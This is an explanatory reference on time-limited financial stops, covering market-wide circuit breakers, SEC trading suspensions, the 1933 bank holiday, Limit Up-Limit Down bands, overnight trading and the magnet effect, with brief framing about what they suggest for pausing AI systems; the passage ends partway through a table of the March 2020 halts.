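# Trading halts, circuit breakers and bank holidays as time-limited emergency powers, and what they suggest for pausing AI systems

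## What a time-limited financial stop is, and the terms needed to follow one

Authorities in the United States can immediately stop people from trading shares or withdrawing money from a bank, without first hearing from those who could be harmed. Some of these stops end automatically. A market-wide circuit breaker halts all stock trading for fifteen minutes or for the rest of the day. A trading suspension stops trading in one company's stock for up to ten business days. A bank holiday, as the term is used here, is a government order that closes banks so that depositors cannot withdraw money. President Franklin D. Roosevelt closed every American bank in March 1933, at first for four days.

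Governments and technology companies now ask similar questions about stopping the training, release or operation of an AI system, since a dangerous system could do harm faster than a court or legislature can act. A stop ordered in a hurry may rest on little evidence, so it matters who can order it, what ends it and who can extend it.

### Exchanges, indexes and liquidity

A share, or stock, is part-ownership of a company. Shares and bonds are both securities, the legal term for investments that people can trade. An exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), is a market that brings together orders to buy and sell securities under common rules. Many smaller companies' shares trade "over the counter" instead, through dealers who quote their own prices. A stock index averages the prices of many shares to show how the market as a whole has moved. The S&P 500, for example, covers about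 500 large American companies. Futures and options are contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or an index. Traders use them to bet on a price or to hedge, which means insuring themselves against a price movement that would lose them money.

A short seller gains when prices fall. He borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before he has to return them. Regulators have long worried that short sellers push a falling market down further, and several of the measures in later sections target short selling.

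The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates these markets. It approves the exchanges' rules, requires companies to publish information and investigates fraud. Its power to stop trading comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The power to close banks belongs to other authorities, chiefly the President, the Treasury and the state governments.

An asset is liquid if its owner can turn it into cash quickly without giving up much of its value. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, measures liquidity as the fraction of an asset's future value, in today's money, that the owner could get by selling it now. A house that would fetch $300,000 after six months on the market, but only $200,000 if sold this week, is not very liquid. Shares in a large company are usually liquid because somebody is nearly always willing to buy them.

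That holds only while the number of sellers is normal. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent. The January 1988 report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms blamed part of the damage on an "illusion of liquidity". Some pension funds and mutual funds had based their strategies on the belief that they could sell huge amounts of stock in a short time. Any one of them might have been able to do so alone, but they could not all do it on the same day.

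### How a sound bank can fail

A bank owes its depositors cash on demand, but it has lent most of that cash to people who will repay it over years, and it cannot sell those loans quickly at a good price. In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw their money because each fears that the others will get there first. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) used a mathematical model to show that this fear alone can start a run, and that a run can bring down a healthy bank.

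Diamond later gave a version with small numbers. A hundred depositors put in $1 each. The bank invests the $100 in projects that return $1 per dollar if it stops them early and $2 if it lets them finish. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early and 75 can wait, but nobody knows at the start which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and $1.813 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 come early, the bank has to cash in $32 of its projects to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which is enough to pay the other 75 the $1.813 each was promised.

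Now suppose the patient depositors expect a rush. Paying $1.28 to 79 people would take $101.12, more than the bank has, so anybody who waits behind them gets nothing. In general, if a fraction *f* of the depositors withdraws early, each one who waits receives

(1 − 1.28*f*) × 2 ÷ (1 − *f*)

dollars. This drops below $1.28 once *f* passes 0.5625. A patient depositor who expects more than 56 of the 100 to withdraw therefore does best to withdraw too, and if all of them think this way the bank fails, just as they feared. Nothing has happened to the projects. Even a newspaper story that many readers know to be false can start the run, Diamond points out, provided they believe that others will act on it.

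Roosevelt gave the public much the same explanation in a March 1933 radio talk, which History Matters reproduces. He said that even the soundest banks could not get enough currency, because they could not sell good assets quickly except at panic prices.

The model also shows why refusing withdrawals can work. If depositors know that the bank will pay the first 25 and then close the counter, the patient ones are sure of their $1.813 and have no reason to run, so the bank never has to suspend payments. But if the number of people who really need their money varies from one time to another, the bank will sometimes have to suspend payments and turn away some depositors who cannot wait. The model also assumes that the bank's investments are good. Officials facing a line of depositors do not know whether they are, and a closure does not repair bad loans.

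### What a stop is for, and what it costs

A stop mainly provides time, which can be used to find counterparties, the people on the other side of a trade. FINRA's *Trading Halts*, a guide from the self-regulatory body for American brokers, describes a routine case in which overnight news leaves a stock with far more buy orders than sell orders, or the reverse, and the exchange delays the stock's opening until more orders come in. The 1988 task force wanted the same for the whole market, so that exchanges could publish the imbalance and attract buyers who thought the shares had become cheap.

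*Stock market circuit breakers*, a review written for the British government, describes models in which well-informed traders withdraw from a volatile market because they cannot tell what price their orders will get. In these models, a halt collects orders into one batch, which makes it safer for those traders to return. A second British review, *Harmonized circuit breakers*, says the case for halts rested more on logic than on evidence, because NYSE's market-wide breaker had by then tripped only once, in 1997. It tripped four more times in March 2020.

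Authorities also stop trading to let information spread or to limit the harm from false information. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on suspensions lists the usual reasons: a company has not filed its reports, its press releases look doubtful, or someone may be manipulating the price. FINRA notes that suspensions, unlike ordinary trading halts, are usually meant to help stop fraud.

The remaining purpose is to separate sound traders and banks from unsound ones. The task force hoped that a pause would let traders settle their debts and check that everyone could still pay. Sorting banks takes longer. During the 1933 closure, officials divided banks into those that could safely reopen, those that needed reorganisation and those that would never reopen, according to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*.

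Much of the harm from these stops falls on people who did nothing wrong. A trading halt locks investors into positions they want to leave, and it can break up a hedge by stopping trade in one half of it. If prices are falling because the news is bad, a halt only delays the fall. The SEC says that a suspension often causes a dramatic drop in a stock's price, and that shares may be worthless if no market for them returns. It gives no advance warning of a suspension, partly to protect its investigations and partly to avoid harming a company it may decide not to suspend. Jabaily quotes a press report that the average citizen's main trouble during the bank holiday was cashing a paycheck.

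The task force answered the objection that halts lock investors in by pointing out that the 1987 crash had also interrupted trading. Order systems clogged, telephone lines jammed and some dealers stopped responding. The task force concluded that a planned halt is better than an accidental one. This is a good argument for having some rule in advance, but it doesn't help choose the threshold for a halt or its length.

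The task force's chairman and executive director, Brady and Glauber, returned to the point in 2020 in *Circuit breakers are doing their job, but don't close the markets*. They defended halts that everyone expects and warned that an unplanned closure can itself cause panic. On the day of the 1987 crash, the SEC's chairman, in answer to a reporter, said of a possible closure that "anything is possible", and the market fell even faster over the next 45 minutes. It is hard to know how much his remark contributed, because prices were already plunging when he spoke.

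### The six parts of a power to stop

Six parts are enough to describe any of these powers.

The *trigger* is the event or finding that allows someone to use the power. It can be a numerical threshold, which anyone can check, or an official's opinion that the public interest requires a stop, which is much harder to dispute.

*Who decides* varies. An agency or a president may order a stop, or it may be automatic. The circuit breaker is an exchange rule that the SEC has approved beforehand, so no official has to choose the moment. Wider powers tend to need more people's consent. The SEC can suspend trading in one stock on its own authority. The same statute lets it stop all securities trading for up to 90 calendar days, but only if the President tells it that he does not disapprove.

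*Scope* is how much a stop covers. A narrow stop spares people who aren't involved in the problem, but activity can move outside it. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that slowing one market sends traders to a connected one. In 1987, the breakdown of NYSE's automated order system did further damage in the futures market, because traders who would have bought futures and sold the matching shares could no longer sell the shares.

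*Duration* is the length of the stop, which a rule may fix, cap or leave open. *Automatic expiry* means that the stop ends at a fixed time unless someone takes a new lawful step to continue it. That step is a *renewal*, and it may rest on new facts or the same ones. If an authority can renew a stop as often as it likes, people can't reliably predict from the stated duration how long they will wait.

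*Reopening conditions* are what must happen before normal activity resumes. A stop can expire before they are met. For example, after an SEC suspension of an over-the-counter stock ends, dealers can still be barred from quoting the stock until a broker reviews current information about the company and files a form with FINRA.

The table's circuit-breaker column follows NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). The columns for the two SEC powers follow the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* and, for how a suspended stock returns to trading, the SEC's bulletin. The last column follows Roosevelt's *Proclamations* (1933) and, for reopening, Jabaily. An emergency order is a wider SEC order, under a separate clause of the same statute, that can change or suspend market rules.

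| | Market-wide circuit breaker | Ten-day trading suspension | SEC emergency order | Bank holiday of 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | SEC's opinion that the public interest and investor protection require it | A major disturbance of the securities markets, or a substantial threat of one | President's finding of a national emergency over withdrawals of gold and currency |
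| **Who decides** | Nobody on the day; the exchanges' rules apply | SEC | SEC; the President can end the order | President |
| **Scope** | All US stocks, and stock options | One named security | Any matter under SEC regulation | All banking institutions; the Treasury can allow exceptions |
| **Duration** | At least 15 minutes at 7% and 13%; rest of the day at 20% | Up to 10 business days | Up to 10 business days | Four days |
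| **Renewal** | No second halt at 7% or 13% on the same day; a fall to the next level starts a new one | The clause does not mention any | Up to 30 calendar days in all, if the SEC finds that the emergency still exists | Continued with no end date, until a further proclamation |
| **Reopening** | An auction in each stock; after a 20% fall, the next trading day | Exchange stocks at once; over-the-counter quotes after a broker's review | Ordinary rules return when the order ends | In stages, under licence |

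Only the emergency order has a written limit on its total length, including extensions. The clause on ten-day suspensions limits how long a suspension can last but has no rule on issuing a second order, and this omission eventually led to a Supreme Court case.

### A test of abuse

People who object to emergency powers often say that officials will abuse them, but they mean several different things by "abuse". This reference uses the word for any of four things. This four-part test is the reference's own, and no court applies it. (The statute does let a court set aside an SEC order for "abuse of discretion", but that is a legal standard with its own case law.) An invented case illustrates each part.

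- *Use outside the stated grounds.* An agency may suspend a stock when investors lack reliable information about the company. It suspends a company whose accounts are in perfect order, because the chief executive has embarrassed a minister.
- *Extension past the limit.* A state official may close a bank for five days. On the fifth evening he signs a new order that gives the same reasons as the first, and he does this every week for three months.
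- *Use to favour someone.* Two equally sound banks stand on the same street. The official in charge of reopening licenses one on Monday, because his brother sits on its board, and keeps the other shut until Friday, by which time many of its customers have moved.
- *Reuse of the authority for another purpose.* A legislature lets the finance minister freeze withdrawals to stop a bank run. Years later, with the banks calm, his successor uses the same law to freeze the accounts of a trade union on strike.

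The first and last parts can overlap, since a purpose the legislature never had in mind will often lie outside the stated grounds too. Only one applies when the law's wording is loose enough to permit the new use. The trade union's lawyers might then lose in court, but the case would still count as abuse here. A mistaken stop, even an expensive one, does not count as abuse if the official acted on the stated grounds, kept to the limit and favoured nobody.

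## How a market-wide circuit breaker starts and ends a halt

The market-wide circuit breaker gives officials little opportunity for abuse in any of these senses, because nobody decides on the day whether to use it. The rule therefore has to specify in advance how large a fall triggers a halt, at what hours it can do so, how long trading stops and how it restarts. The New York Stock Exchange's version is Rule 7.12, and the other American stock exchanges have equivalent rules. The thresholds proved wrong twice before they reached their present values. In 1997 the breaker halted a market that was working well, and in 2010 a sudden crash reversed just short of the first threshold.

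### The rule as an algorithm

According to NYSE's guide, the rule works as follows (all times are New York time).

1. Take the S&P 500's closing value from the previous trading day. Levels 1, 2 and 3 lie 7, 13 and 20 percent below it.
2. Compare the index with these levels throughout the trading day.
3. If the index falls to Level 1 between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., halt trading in all stocks for at least 15 minutes. Do the same at Level 2. Each of these two levels can cause only one halt a day.
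4. If the index reaches Level 1 or Level 2 at 3:25 p.m. or later, keep trading.
5. If it falls to Level 3 at any time in the trading day, stop trading for the rest of that day.
6. After a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, reopen each stock with an auction. If a stock has not reopened by 3:50 p.m., leave it shut until the closing auction.

Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 3,000. Level 1 is then 2,790, Level 2 is 2,610 and Level 3 is 2,400. If the index falls to 2,790 at 10:40 a.m., trading stops until at least 10:55. If it then recovers to 2,850 and drops back to 2,780, trading continues, because Level 1 has already caused its one halt for the day. At 2,610 trading stops for another 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. At 2,400 the market closes for the day, even if only five minutes remain. If the index instead ends the day at 2,550, the next day's levels are 2,371.50, 2,218.50 and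 2,040.

Because the reference value resets every night, the breaker responds only to fast falls. An index that lost 6 percent a day for five days would fall from 3,000 to about 2,202, a loss of 27 percent, without triggering a halt.

The 3:25 cut-off helps the market close in an orderly way at 4:00, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the current rule permanent. A halt that begins just before 3:25 ends just before 3:40, which leaves about ten minutes for reopening auctions.

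During a halt, traders can cancel their orders or enter new ones for the reopening auction on the exchange that lists the stock. On NYSE, a firm called a designated market maker runs each auction by computer, or by hand if conditions require it. On two sister exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, a computer looks for a price within a set range. If it finds none, it widens the range and tries again five minutes later. A stock therefore stays halted for at least 15 minutes, and sometimes longer. After each of the four halts of March 2020, every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end, and all other stocks within 30.

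A Level 3 halt used to keep each stock closed until its home exchange opened the next day. NYSE applied to change this on 16 March 2020, the day of that month's third halt (Federal Register, 2020), and the SEC waived the usual 30-day wait. A Level 3 halt now lasts only for the rest of the day, and exchanges can trade from their normal early hours the next morning. NYSE conceded that these early sessions have no circuit breaker, but it thought keeping a familiar routine was more important. Nobody has data on whether it was right, because the index never came close to falling 20 percent in a day in March 2020.

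### Stopping every market at once

The same US share trades on more than a dozen exchanges and also privately, through brokers, so a halt on one exchange would only send sellers to the others. The CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* describes how a halt reaches the whole market. Two central data feeds, the securities information processors, collect prices from all the exchanges and send them out. The same feeds carry the halt message, and each exchange stops trading when it arrives. FINRA halts trading away from the exchanges and rejects reports of trades made during the halt. The options exchanges also stop trading and cancel any trades made during the halt.

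When a halt looks likely, NYSE opens a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing organisations, which guarantee payment between buyers and sellers. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where S&P 500 futures trade, does not subscribe to the stock-price feeds, so its staff wait for the announcement on the call and then halt trading by hand. In March 2020 the CME stopped trading about a minute after each breach, according to the timings NYSE gave in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed* (2021). About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the gap, and the CME let those trades stand, while the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades of their own. More than 9,000 stocks halted on time. The CME's delay did no obvious damage, but it let some traders sell futures when nobody could sell the shares.

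The circuit breaker also depends on a single index, the S&P 500, which a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates at three data centres. As of 2022 the calculation had no fully independent backup, and NYSE admitted, according to the SEC's order, that the index "remains a single point of failure". S&P Dow Jones Indices promised to have a separate body calculate the index as well.

Even a correctly calculated index can lag behind the market, because it uses each stock's latest price and a stock that has stopped trading has no new one. The SEC asked for comments on whether halts in many single stocks could make the index stale and so delay a market-wide halt, and whether a large enough number of them should trigger the breaker directly (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, 2011). The market-wide halts in March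 2020 didn't settle either question, because very few single-stock pauses came before them.

### The Brady report and the first thresholds

The exchanges adopted circuit breakers because of the events of 20 October 1987, the day after the crash. By midday sellers so outnumbered buyers that trading had stopped in many stocks. Several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating, and there were rumours that some clearinghouses were in financial trouble. Prices then rallied, which averted anything worse. This account comes from a review by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the three main financial regulators.

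The 1988 task force report, usually called the Brady report after the group's chairman, proposed replacing accidental halts like these with planned ones coordinated across the stock, options and futures markets.

The Working Group proposed specific triggers and halt lengths in May 1988, and the exchanges began adopting them that October. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. At the time those were falls of about 12 and 19 percent. When the SEC approved the rule, it said the halts were not meant to keep the market from reaching new price levels.

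The Working Group had expected to review the thresholds every quarter so that they would keep representing about the same percentage falls. But they stayed at 250 and 400 points for more than eight years while share prices climbed, and by July 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5 percent. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had been uneasy about this since 1995 and urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds. The exchanges first halved the length of the halts. In early 1997 they raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, which the SEC still thought too low.

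| Approved | Index | Thresholds | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (by then 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30%, converted to points each quarter | 30 minutes to 2 hours, or the rest of the day, depending on the level and the hour |
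| May 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20%, recalculated daily | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

### The halt of 27 October 1997

The breaker tripped for the first time nine years after its adoption. At 1:59 p.m. on 27 October 1997 the Dow came within seven points of the first threshold, then recovered about 70 points. At 2:36 it was down 350 points, and trading stopped until 3:06. By 3:30 it was down 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt, but only half an hour of the trading day remained, so the market closed early. The Dow fell further the next morning but finished the day up 4.7 percent.

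The first halt began when the Dow had fallen 4.54 percent. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Matching the percentage loss of October 1987 would have taken a drop of about 1,740 points.

Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets examined whether the halt did any good and found no sign that anyone had needed it. Brokers were not short of cash, and their order systems had no backlog. Most traders waited out the half hour, and few new orders came in. Half of the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE reopened within two minutes of the halt's end, faster than on an ordinary morning four days earlier. The staff also suspected that fear of an early close had sped up the second fall, but would not draw a firm conclusion from one event. They warned that an early close on a day when many options expired could have caused heavy losses for firms unable to adjust their hedges.

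This verdict suited the SEC and the CFTC, which had asked for higher thresholds before the halt, but the figures support it. The exchanges had also greatly expanded the capacity of their computer systems since 1987, so a volume of orders that would once have overwhelmed them now caused little trouble.

A smaller NYSE measure from the same period, the "sidecar" rule, became outdated in the same way. If S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, the exchange held computerised orders for baskets of stocks in a separate file for five minutes. NYSE never changed the 12-point trigger after 1988. The sidecar operated 37 times in 1997 alone, and it never collected an imbalance large enough to justify halting a stock.

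The rule of April 1998 set the triggers as percentage falls instead of fixed point falls. A 10 percent fall would halt trading for an hour before 2:00 p.m., for half an hour between 2:00 and 2:30, and not at all after that. A 20 percent fall brought longer halts, and a 30 percent fall closed the market for the day. The afternoon exceptions were there because regulators wanted the market to have an orderly close whenever possible.

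### The flash crash and the 2012 redesign

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the market dropped 9 percent and then rebounded. The fall was twice as large in percentage terms as the one that had stopped trading in 1997, but it did not reach the 10 percent needed to trigger the breaker. Under the afternoon exception, even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading at 2:30 p.m. or later.

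An advisory committee of the SEC and the CFTC recommended that the exchanges consider reforming the breaker, and on 31 May 2012 the SEC approved the thresholds that still apply. A 9 percent fall would now cross Level 1. The redesign replaced the Dow, which covers only 30 companies, with the much broader S&P 500. It also shortened the halts to 15 minutes to suit electronic markets, and the shorter halts allowed the first two levels to stay in force until 3:25 p.m.

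The exchanges' 2021 study found that the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962, and four of those falls caused the halts of March 2020. On 11 March 2020, between the first and second halts, the index fell 6.07 percent without triggering a halt. No calculation shows that 7 percent is a better threshold than 8, but the argument for 7 is that it avoids the error of 1997, when the breaker tripped on a fairly common fall, and would have halted trading in the crash of 2010.

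### Price bands for single stocks

An extreme price in one stock does not trigger a market-wide breaker while the index is calm. The exchanges dealt with that through a second mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The SEC approved it as a trial on the same day as the new breaker, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. During regular hours, LULD prevents each stock from trading outside a band around its recent average price, and the band moves with the price.

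Suppose a large company's share has been trading at $100, with a price band 5 percent either side, and somebody enters a huge sell order by mistake. Without the band, the order might run through all the normal bids and trade at $60, but the band prevents trades below $95. Once sellers are offering shares at $95, the stock enters a "limit state". If buyers take those shares within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock must pause trading in it, normally for five minutes, and then hold an auction. If the share is really worth $88, perhaps because the company has just lost its main customer, the price can fall to that level in the auction, and a new band forms around it.

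The bands thus block mistaken trades, and the pauses allow for real changes in value. Unlike the market-wide breaker, the mechanism applies to rises as well as falls. The listing exchange also has a little discretion, since it may pause a stock if the best bid or offer lies outside the band, even when the 15-second rule does not apply. The plan's operating committee reviewed 2025 and saw no need to change the width of the bands.

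When a market-wide halt ends, NYSE's exchanges resume trading in a stock listed elsewhere only after receiving new price bands for it.

### Ten years as a pilot

The 2012 breaker was itself a temporary rule, approved as a pilot to last as long as the Limit Up-Limit Down pilot. When the SEC made Limit Up-Limit Down permanent in April 2019, the exchanges gave the breaker its own expiry date of 18 October 2019, which they later moved to October 2020, October 2021 and finally 18 March 2022. NYSE asked for another year in October 2020 so that the exchanges could study that spring's halts (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate*, Federal Register). The SEC made the rule permanent on 16 March 2022, one day after the date on its notice of another extension, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*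 (2022).

For most of that decade the market never fell 7 percent, so the pilot produced nothing to study, and its expiry dates led only to occasional renewal filings. The last expiry date may have helped the SEC get changes to the rule. When NYSE asked in July 2021 to make the rule permanent, the SEC hesitated because the proposal included neither a continuing check on whether the design still suited the market nor a requirement that NYSE itself take part in tests. NYSE added both in February 2022, less than three weeks before the pilot was due to lapse.

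The permanent rule therefore requires the trading firms that NYSE designates to test, at least once a year, whether they can receive the halt and restart messages and send orders after a halt. They must report any message they couldn't process. NYSE must join every industry-wide test and keep the records. Within six months of any halt, the exchanges and FINRA must send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. They must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5 percent, and whenever one of them changes how it reopens after a halt.

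The 5 percent review is the most useful of these duties because it covers near misses. Under such a rule, the flash crash would have led to a review even though no market-wide halt took place. The SEC found that the breaker had worked as designed in March 2020, but called the evidence on whether it calmed prices inconclusive.

### Trading at night

The breaker dates from a time when nearly all trading in American shares took place during the day, but some brokers now offer overnight trading through private venues called alternative trading systems. According to The Business Times' *Wall Street is preparing for a stock market that never sleeps* (2026), about $7.4 billion of shares traded on an average night in August 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier but still under 1 percent of all trading. The exchanges Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X plan to start overnight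 sessions on Sunday 6 December 2026.

24X opened in October 2025 as the first exchange with approval to trade 23 hours a day, but it had not begun overnight trading by August 2026. Its own rules forbid overnight trading until the central data feeds run at night, as the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief to 24X National Exchange LLC* (2026) explains. The SEC refused to let it start early. If the feeds don't start running at night in December as planned, 24X may begin without them on 24 January 2027, under conditions.

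The market-wide breaker does not cover early or overnight trading. Levels 1 and 2 apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. Level 3 applies at any time in the trading day, but NYSE's early session has no market-wide protection, according to the exchange's 2020 notice. The SEC's new overnight rules, in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), protect only single stocks.

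From 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., each stock will have a fixed price band based on its official close and its last normal-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20 percent below the lower of these prices to 20 percent above the higher one. If a stock closes at $50 and its last normal-sized trade by 7:45 is at $55, it can move between $40 and $66 that night. Trading does not pause automatically when the price reaches the edge of the band, but the listing exchange may halt the stock if it judges this necessary, for example because orders keep arriving outside the band. A halted stock stays shut for the rest of the night.

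The exchanges accepted that such bands can keep a price from reaching its true level. But they argued in Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) that mistaken trades in a thin market are the greater danger, and that traders can settle a halted stock's price the next morning, when more people are trading. They call the fixed bands temporary and intend to replace them once they have data. In a 2025 poll of members of the exchange MEMX, 74 percent wanted price bands at all hours, according to MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025). MEMX itself doubted whether halts would add anything at night.

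So if bad news took 15 percent off every share at two in the morning, each stock would still be inside its band and trading would continue. S&P 500 futures in Chicago do have an overnight limit, which the CME raised from 5 to 7 percent in 2020, so futures could reach their limit while the underlying shares kept falling. The breaker could act only after the market opened at 9:30, but it would then act almost at once, because it measures the fall from the previous day's close. On 16 March 2020, after a night of heavy selling in futures, the index crossed Level 1 one second after the open.

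### What is gained and lost when nobody decides

No committee could have met in that one second, so speed is the plainest advantage of an automatic rule, but predictability may matter more. Everyone knows the thresholds before the market opens, so firms can rehearse and traders do not have to guess what an official is thinking, as they did in 1987 when the SEC's chairman spoke of a possible closure. There is also no official whom a bank with large losses could ask for an early halt, or a politician could ask for a longer one. The drafters could still write a rule that favoured somebody, but only in a published proposal that the SEC must approve.

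The drawback of this is that nobody can call off an unnecessary halt. In a 1998 letter signed by four officials, including Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets wrote that markets should stay open as long as they work efficiently. An official watching the screens at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997 could have seen that orders were going through normally. But with the Dow down 350 points and the tenth anniversary of the 1987 crash just past, the official might still have halted trading to be safe.

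Discretion would have helped less in 2010. The market fell and recovered in one afternoon, probably too fast for an agency to work out what was happening, agree on a halt and announce it. Only a better rule, written beforehand, would have stopped trading in time.

An automatic rule also keeps operating after the conditions that justified it have changed. Between 1988 and 1996 the first threshold fell from 12 percent to 4.5 percent, although nobody had decided to make the breaker more sensitive. Setting the thresholds as percentages fixed that problem, but overnight trading is now making the hours in the rule outdated. Correction has been slow. The SEC and the CFTC were worried by 1995, but the exchanges moved to percentages only in 1998, after the needless halt. The redesign that followed the flash crash took two years. An agency that decides case by case can change its mind the same afternoon,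 but investors then have to trust its reasons.

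## What halts do to prices and to traders who expect them

An automatic rule spares investors from guessing at an official's reasons, but it also lets them see a halt coming. When the S&P 500 is down 6 percent, every trader knows that a fall of one more percentage point will halt trading, and can sell before it does. Some economists think this makes the halt more likely, because traders who expect it push prices faster towards the threshold. They call this the magnet effect. (AI developers who expected a pause might speed up their work in the same way.) The theory is persuasive, and China's experience in January 2016 fits it well. The American halts of March 2020 don't settle the matter, although the exchanges have argued that they count against the theory.

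### A cure for runs, or a cause of them

One argument for trading halts is that a pause can make more information available to traders and so lead to a better allocation of shares. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) traces this argument to Greenwald and Stein (1991).

A second argument is that a crash is a kind of bank run. An investor who would otherwise keep her shares sells them because she expects everyone else to sell and the price to fall. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe the circuit breaker as the standard tool against such runs. On this view, a halt stops a run on shares in the same way that suspending withdrawals stops a run on deposits in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

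The comparison is imperfect because the patient depositor in Diamond's example is certain to get her $1.813 if she waits through a suspension, while a shareholder who waits through a halt has no such promise. The price may be much lower when trading resumes, so the prospect of a halt may give her a reason to sell before it starts. Chen and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Bernardo and Welch in which the threat that buyers will later be scarce is enough to start a run, and during a trading halt there are no buyers at all.

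### Why leveraged holders sell early

Subrahmanyam's 1994 model is about people who have to trade whatever the price. For example, a pension fund might have to sell $50 million of shares today to pay its members. It would normally spread the sales over the afternoon. If it fears a halt at two o'clock, it sells everything by half past one, when fewer buyers are around, so each sale moves the price further. Bringing orders forward in this way makes prices more volatile.

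Chen and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming that anybody has to trade. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's value will grow. The optimists use leverage, which means they borrow money from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. The pessimists also sell short. Both groups adjust their positions continuously while the market is open. If the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day.

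An investor who bought shares with borrowed money needs to be able to sell them, because if the price drops far enough while the market is shut, they will be worth less than his debt. Optimists therefore have to sell any shares they bought with borrowed money by the time the market closes. The buyers are pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth.

While the market is open and no closure threatens, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by how much of the total wealth each group owns:

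price = 1 ÷ (optimists' share of wealth ÷ optimists' valuation + pessimists' share of wealth ÷ pessimists' valuation)

Suppose the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and value the stock at $100, while the pessimists value it at $98. The price is then about $99.80. At closure the price has to be $98, however little money the pessimists have. The stock loses $1.80 without any bad news about the company.

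Everyone in the model can foresee this loss, so it affects prices well before the halt. The optimists start to reduce their borrowing as the price nears the threshold, and their selling pushes it closer. With a threshold of 5 percent, a gap of 2 percent between the two valuations and an underlying volatility of 3 percent a day, volatility reaches 6 percent at the threshold a quarter of the way through the day. Without a circuit breaker, it never goes much above 3.2 percent. The effect is stronger early in the day and when the pessimists are poor, because the price then has further to drop to reach their valuation.

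The breaker also has benefits in the model. It makes very large daily price swings less common, though it makes moderate ones more common, and it protects investors with mistaken beliefs, who lose money on average while they can trade. The published version by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) leaves open whether investors as a whole gain or lose. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the answer depends on whether people trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

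Two assumptions make the model harsher than the American rule. Its halt closes the market for the rest of the day, as at Level 3, whereas a Level 1 halt can end after 15 minutes. The main results also assume that investors' only safe assets are loans to each other. If safe bonds are plentiful and the optimists are rich enough to own the whole market without borrowing, a breaker can raise the price and lower volatility.

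If regulators choose a threshold by counting how often the market fell that far before the rule existed, they will underestimate how often the rule will trip.

The researchers tested their predictions on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp downward moves became more likely. Volatility rose most steeply close to the threshold. These results fit the model, but a market that has fallen 6 percent is usually in turmoil anyway. Before the first halt of a day, the distance to the threshold is 7 percent minus the day's fall, so it is hard to distinguish fear of the halt from fear of whatever caused the fall. Earlier studies, mostly of futures, gave mixed results, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy.

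### The four American halts of March 2020

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the fullest record of these halts. The exchanges and FINRA wrote it at the SEC's request, with advisers from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four trading firms. The exchanges were therefore judging their own rule, with help from some of their largest customers.

| Date | Halt began | Fall at the day's low | Fall at the close |
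|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
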